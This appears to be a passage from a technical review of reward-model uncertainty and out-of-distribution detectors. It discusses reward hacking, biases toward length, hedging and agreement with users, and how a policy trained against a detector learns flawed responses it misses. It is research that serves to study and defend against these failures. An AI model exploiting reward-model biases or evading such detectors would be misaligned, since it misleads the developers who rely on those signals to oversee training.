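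Part of the improvement comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompts require the answer to follow four hash marks. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems, most responses contain the right number but some ignore the format. Selecting by prediction error filters out the responses that don't follow the format because most of the policy's responses do. In one example, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution without the hash marks. Including the prediction error moved it down to 996th place.

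A simple program could check for hash marks, but Yu and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement remains among correctly formatted responses. They also don't appear to compare the method with choosing the most common final answer, a standard approach in mathematics that similarly favors typical responses. They call the method an effective detector of OOD text, but they measure the accuracy of the chosen answers and report no AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones.

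The choice of features matters a great deal. A separate GSM8K test compared the reward model's features with those of a random network, as in the original form of random network distillation:

| λ | Reward model features: best | Reward model features: 512 | Random features: best | Random features: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 78.9% | 71.2% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
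| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| 1 (error alone) | 81.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |

With random features, using the prediction error recovers less than half of the accuracy lost by *N* = 512 and slightly lowers peak accuracy. The reward model's features apparently distinguish responses in ways that matter for the task. Features from deeper layers also worked better. In a smaller test, accuracy at the largest *N* rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten.

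Yu and colleagues also prove that the method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting where responses are Gaussian vectors and both the true and the learned reward are linear. The learned reward is exactly right in some directions, which stand for familiar features, and wrong in the others. If the false part of the reward varies as much as the true part and is independent of it, ordinary best-of-N achieves only 71% of the best possible true reward. Penalizing the prediction error brings this share close to 100% as *N* grows, provided the error measures how far a response extends in the unfamiliar directions.

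The proof assumes that all the reward model's errors come from unfamiliar features, which a developer can't take for granted. In this version of the theoretical model, the true reward from ordinary best-of-N also keeps rising with *N*, so the model doesn't reproduce the decline seen in the experiments.

Because the reference responses come from the policy, the error can be small on text unlike anything in the preference data, which is also a weakness of distance from the SFT responses. The error would be large for a rare but excellent solution and small for a mistake the policy often makes.

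### Uncertainty methods on equal terms

Researchers usually test one uncertainty method with one reward model, so their results are hard to compare. *RewardUQ* trains four methods on the same three preference datasets, starting from the same families of models, and tests them all on RewardBench:

- An ensemble of 20 small output networks on a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which also change the inner layers.
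- Dropout in a policy trained directly on preference pairs, whose probabilities imply a reward.
- A single linear output layer with a formula for its uncertainty, similar to the last-layer uncertainty of Zhang, Ton and colleagues.

Each method gives a reward and an uncertainty *u*, which define a range from *r* − β*u* to *r* + β*u*. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. *RewardUQ* then ranks the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors. With *w* as the accuracy, *CT* as the share of all pairs that are confident and correct, and *CF* as the share that are confident and wrong:

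$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{CT}{w + 0.2\,(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w}$$

The linear layer had the highest score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of output networks on one dataset. Methods that use frozen features did well when the language model had already been trained as a reward model, while the adapters and dropout did better when they started from a general model. A full set of adapters therefore has no clear advantage over a formula for a single output layer.

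The score itself has a weakness. Here are three made-up models that all get 80 of 100 pairs right:

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about everything | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Useful uncertainty | 40 | 4 | 0.37 |
| Confidence unrelated to correctness | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |

The model with useful uncertainty is right on 91% of its confident predictions, yet it scores slightly lower than a model that is never uncertain. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs and also checks calibration when choosing settings. But a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a method can identify its unreliable predictions.

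The ranges were generally well calibrated, but their error rose sharply for the ensemble of output networks on a general model with 32 billion parameters. This error counts only cases where the actual preference rate falls outside the range, so a method could get a perfect result by making every range extremely wide.

*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning and best-of-N, so it doesn't show which method would detect responses from a policy that exploits the reward model. The pairs in RewardBench are fixed and were not chosen for containing responses that these models overrate. The comparison also omits SNGP and prediction error.

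### When distance and disagreement diverge

Models should normally disagree more on inputs far from the training data, where the data constrains them less. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports a case in which distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions.

The experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference pairs, using three values of a setting that controls how close the policy stays to its starting point. It then trained the policy with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the same preference data.

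As the setting rose from 0.31 to 2.38, the average cosine distance between the policy's responses and the center of the training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. The average disagreement among the three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then to 2.09. The paper reports rank correlations of −1 for distance and +1 for disagreement.

Each correlation rests on three points. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so two unrelated quantities have a one-in-six chance of a perfect rank correlation in a given direction. Three points therefore cannot support a claim of statistical significance at the 5% level, which the paper makes for its main result. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.012 in distance is more than noise.

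The two measurements also concern different responses. The paper describes measuring distance before reinforcement learning and disagreement during it. The policy may have moved away from the training data in between, so the results don't show that the models disagreed about the same responses that were close to that data.

The paper doesn't mention centering the rewards, so offsets between the reward models may also contribute to the disagreement. Offsets that depend only on the prompt should affect all three settings about equally, because the settings used the same problems and reward models. Such offsets could account for much of the disagreement in every setting, but probably not for the increase between settings.

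The paper's main claim, that staying closer to the starting point leads to more reward hacking, depends on a fragile measure. The measure divides reward and accuracy by their values at the first step, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and counts only positive gaps as hacking. With the lowest setting, the gap fell to about −3 million, which is plausible only if the initial accuracy was almost zero. Almost any later correct answer would then produce a huge negative gap, which counts as no hacking, so the low figure for hacking in that setting may come from dividing by a number close to zero. The paper's conclusion also describes the responses as moving out of the training distribution, which contradicts its own distance measurement.

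Distance from the training data and disagreement between reward models could plausibly flag different responses. Two solutions to a math problem may have the same style and differ in only one digit. Both would be close to the training data in the hidden features, but reward models that learned from noisy labels could easily disagree about which is better. A string of random words is far from the data, yet every model in an ensemble may give it the same low reward. Measuring distance and centered disagreement on the same responses, with several training runs for each setting, would show how often such cases occur.

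## Errors that shift detectors miss

Even a detector that separated shifted pairs from familiar ones without a single mistake would miss most of a reward model's errors, because most errors occur on familiar pairs. Take 800 familiar pairs and 200 pairs with shifted responses, and use the accuracies that LeVine and colleagues measured on English and translated summaries, 72.3% and 65.7%. If the detector flags exactly the 200 shifted pairs, it catches this share of all errors:

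$$\frac{200 \times 0.343}{200 \times 0.343 + 800 \times 0.277} = \frac{68.6}{290.2} \approx 24\%$$

Two hundred pairs picked at random would contain about 58 errors, and perfect shift detection finds only 11 more than that. The detector's AUROC is 100% for finding shifted pairs and 53% for finding errors.

The share of errors caught depends on the reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs. If that accuracy were 95%, the same flags would catch 63% of the errors. Some of the errors on familiar pairs are probably label noise, since people often disagree about summaries, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs isn't meant to find those.

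### Preferences for length, style and position

A reward model can learn from its preference pairs that longer or better-formatted answers tend to win. When this rule leads to a mistake, the input may look ordinary.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this problem. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

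Each prompt in the benchmark has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy pairs and the less elaborate style in the three hard pairs. In the other three, the styles match. The reward model with the best overall result in 2024 got 89.0% of the easy pairs right, 74.7% of the pairs with matching styles and 46.6% of the hard pairs. It got 28.4% of the hard math pairs right.

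An easy pair might contain a long correct answer and a short wrong one, and a hard pair a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Both contain the same kinds of text on the same topic, so a score that only measures how unusual the text is should be about equal for the two. Yet the reward model's accuracy differs by 42 points. (Newer reward models may do better on these pairs. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test for bias toward style.)

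The preference can also run the other way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, asked five reward models to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to grade-school math problems. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. The correct ones averaged 171 words in the short version and 477 in a long version of the same solution. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution:

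| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model does no better than guessing when the two solutions have similar lengths, but appears competent when the correct one is longer. The four newer models do worse on long correct solutions. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models went too far in trying to remove the usual preference for length. A 477-word solution to a grade-school problem may be slightly unusual, so a detector might flag some of these pairs.

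LeVine and colleagues used the same DeBERTa model to test the energy score. The model's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length on a broad set of responses. The energy score is close to minus the higher reward, so long responses would tend to score as familiar, including those whose length has inflated their reward.

Fein and colleagues found three other preferences that depend on very ordinary features of the text:

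- **Hedging.** Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" made the models choose it over a direct wrong answer less often, by 23 percentage points on average.
- **Position.** When the prompt listed the possible answers, accuracy depended on whether the correct one came first or last. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference was 24 points on math problems but about 3 points or less on three other sets of questions.
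- **Agreement with the user.** When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise got right, the models preferred to agree with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Hedged answers, lists and users with opinions are common in chatbot conversations, so a shift detector probably wouldn't flag most of these inputs, though Fein and colleagues didn't test a detector.

They corrected some of the biases directly. For length, they averaged the hidden features of long correct solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to a vector *p* of length 1. They then removed this direction from the features *h* before computing the reward:

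$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This raised the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and hardly changed its accuracy on short ones. The same method reduced the bias against hedging and, for some models, the effect of position. It couldn't stop the models from agreeing with wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as making them agree less with correct ones. The method also requires a developer to already know about a bias and have examples of it, which a shift detector wouldn't provide.

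### Small rewordings

Changing a few words shifts an input only slightly but can make a reward model much less accurate. When Wu and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase prompts and responses in ordinary, fluent English, at least seven of their ten reward models lost between 8 and 16 points of accuracy.

In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the incorrect solution always gives it under a heading. One test swapped these formats, which hardly changed the text but lowered one reward model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. Both formats were already in the original data, so the swap changed only their association with right and wrong answers.

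*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence instead of accuracy. For each pair of responses, it computes the Bradley-Terry probability of the better response before and after a change and takes the difference. To test whether the average drop could be due to chance, it compares that drop with the averages from randomly flipping the signs of the differences. Replacing important words in the responses with synonyms caused a statistically significant drop in confidence in 20 of 26 reward models.

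The maximum softmax probability (MSP) would reveal only some of these drops. Suppose a reward model gives the better response a probability of 80%, and rewording lowers this to 60%. The MSP also falls to 60%, which a developer could notice. But if the probability falls to 20%, the model now gives the worse response a probability of 80%, so the MSP does not change.

### Harmless novelty

Shift detectors also flag inputs that the reward model scores accurately. Suppose a policy that used to answer cooking questions in paragraphs starts giving correct answers in tables. The tables are unfamiliar, but the reward model may rank them as accurately as it ranked the paragraphs.

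In one of their tests, Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks before and after every prompt and response. Such inputs are unusual, yet none of the ten reward models lost more than 2 points of accuracy. One model's accuracy was 92% both before and after the change. If a detector flagged every altered pair, that model would be wrong on about 80 of every 1,000 flagged pairs, the same as for unaltered pairs.

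Adding a made-up username or web link was equally harmless in that experiment. But Zang and colleagues found that adding a web link to the prompt significantly lowered confidence in 13 of 26 models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments used different models and pairs, and a change can lower a model's confidence without affecting which response it ranks higher.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer handles it. If a detector wrongly flags a response formatted as a table, sending the response to a stronger judge wastes one call, but subtracting a penalty from its reward teaches the policy to avoid tables, even if users prefer them.

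For harmless shifts, making the reward model robust would be better than flagging the inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument for classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and warn that improving detection can reduce robustness. When they trained an image classifier to be unsure about a set of outlier pictures, detection improved on most of their tests, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures that had changed in appearance but not in class.

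The argument may be even stronger for reward models than for classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has no correct label for an airplane, so flagging the picture is the best it can do. A reward model trained on cooking questions can still correctly rank two answers about tax law, because one is usually better than the other. Only extreme inputs, such as two strings of random words, have no correct ranking.

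Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model more robust by penalizing it during training for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On chat prompts, their changes to the test pairs, taken together, lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 15.3 points, from 93.6% to 78.3%. The model trained with the penalty lost 7.9 points, from 90.5% to 82.6%. Its drop was smaller partly because it was less accurate on the original pairs, but it was also more accurate than the ordinary model on the changed pairs, even though most of the changes weren't paraphrases.

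### Training a policy against the detector

A detector may work well on responses that weren't selected to evade it, yet fail once its score becomes part of the training objective. The policy can then score higher either by writing better responses or by writing bad ones that the detector doesn't flag. This argument is based on reasoning about optimization, not on an experimental result.

Best-of-N selection shows how it could happen. Suppose 1% of the SFT model's responses have a flaw that the reward model rates above everything else. The detector removes 90% of these flawed responses, leaving 0.1% of all responses with an undetected flaw. The table gives the chance that the selected response has the flaw:

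| Candidates (*N*) | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With the detector, it takes ten times as many candidates to reach the same failure rate. That is useful if the developer stops at 100 candidates, but the failure rate still rises as more are sampled. The detector in this example is as accurate as before, but selection picks out the cases it misses. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect by making the undetected flaw more and more common.

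A low detector score no longer shows that the responses are good once the model has been trained to lower that score, as with Miao and colleagues' distance penalty, although the penalty may still be worth using. A developer who also wants a warning signal could keep a different detector out of training. The developer should not use that detector to choose when to stop training or which settings to use, because picking the run with the lowest score also optimizes against the detector.

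### Unfamiliarity, uncertainty and errors

Li and colleagues' main criticism is that many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. Scores based on a classifier's outputs measure its uncertainty about the label. Scores based on distance measure whether the learned features are unusual, and a classifier learns only the features required for its task. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which doesn't require learning the difference between cats and dogs. The Mahalanobis distance then detected pictures of dogs with an AUROC of only 54%.

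Using more features doesn't fully solve the problem, because many are irrelevant to the shift. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to choose these directions, and directions that helped with one set of pictures made detection worse on others. A simple combination of distance and MSP helped with some models and datasets but had no clear advantage on others.

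They also question using epistemic uncertainty, because it shrinks as the training data grow even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their test with three classes of images, more training data made detection worse.

Li and colleagues aim to detect unfamiliar inputs, but wrongly flagging a familiar input can still help find errors. For example, a photograph of several objects can make a classifier uncertain even though it comes from the training distribution, and someone looking for errors would want to check it.

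Failing to flag inputs from a new dataset can also be harmless. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. More than 95% of the SNLI inputs passed a threshold set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. If the model's answers on SNLI are right, the detector hasn't missed anything that needs correcting.

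Unfamiliarity still matters when a developer decides where to collect new labels. Suppose a reward model makes mistakes on tax law because its training data contained none. A few hundred labeled tax questions could improve its rewards on thousands of later ones. Labeling more pairs of equally good cooking answers would improve it little, even if its rankings often differ from the labels there. A detector that finds the tax questions is useful for choosing what to label, even when the reward model happens to rank most of the answers to them correctly.

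New labels also show how accurate the reward model is on the unfamiliar inputs, which can't be inferred from its accuracy on familiar pairs. With 100 labeled pairs and an accuracy of 66%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points. That is enough to detect a reward model that is guessing, but not to distinguish 66% from 72%.

### Measuring how well a score finds errors

Plotting accuracy against coverage, the share of pairs a developer keeps, is a more useful test than separating two datasets. A researcher sorts labeled pairs by their OOD score, discards the most out-of-distribution pairs first, and computes the reward model's accuracy on the rest. If the score finds errors, accuracy rises as coverage falls.

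The table shows such curves for the 1,000 pairs from the start of this section. The shift detector discards all 200 shifted pairs first, then familiar pairs in random order. The made-up error score divides 1,000 pairs into five groups of 200, in which the reward model is right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% of the time. It discards the group with the lowest accuracy first.

| Share of pairs kept | Random choice | Perfect shift detector | Made-up error score |
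|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| 80% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| 60% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 81.7% |
| 40% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 95.0% |

The shift detector can't raise accuracy above 72.3%, the reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs. The error score can raise it much further, even though its AUROC for finding errors is only 71% and it might be useless for identifying translated text.

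A curve like this is only informative if the pairs resemble those the reward model will see in use. If the reward model is used to train a policy, the pairs should include the policy's own responses. A researcher could save responses at several points in a training run, have people compare pairs from each point, and draw a separate curve for each. Combining the pairs from all points into one curve would favor a score that merely rises as training goes on. The pairs should also include responses with very high rewards, because selection and reinforcement learning make those common.

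Zang and colleagues ran a related experiment with real policies, but it tested reward models rather than detectors. They chose five reward models whose confidence fell little under their changes and five whose confidence fell more. With each reward model, they trained one policy under normal conditions and another with altered prompts and instructions to respond in unusual styles. GPT-5 compared the two policies. The more a reward model's confidence had fallen, the less often the policy from the altered training won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from both extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. Another limitation is that the unusual responses came from the instructions rather than from a policy discovering that they earned high rewards.

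Results for prompts and responses should be separate as well. The chat results from the same paper show why. The table gives the number of reward models, out of 26, whose confidence fell significantly after each change:

| Change to the prompt | Models | Change to the response | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis, such as quotation marks | 2 | More length and detail | 4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown formatting | 9 |
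| Typing errors | 11 | Translation with added detail and formatting | 11 |
| Random username | 12 | Synonyms | 20 |
| Random web link | 13 | Translation | 22 |

Changes to responses caused more of these drops overall, but a random web link in the prompt affected more models than Markdown formatting in the response. Reporting only one average for prompts and one for responses would hide this. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much it will affect a reward model, since translation alone affected twice as many models as translation with added detail and formatting, which changes the text more.
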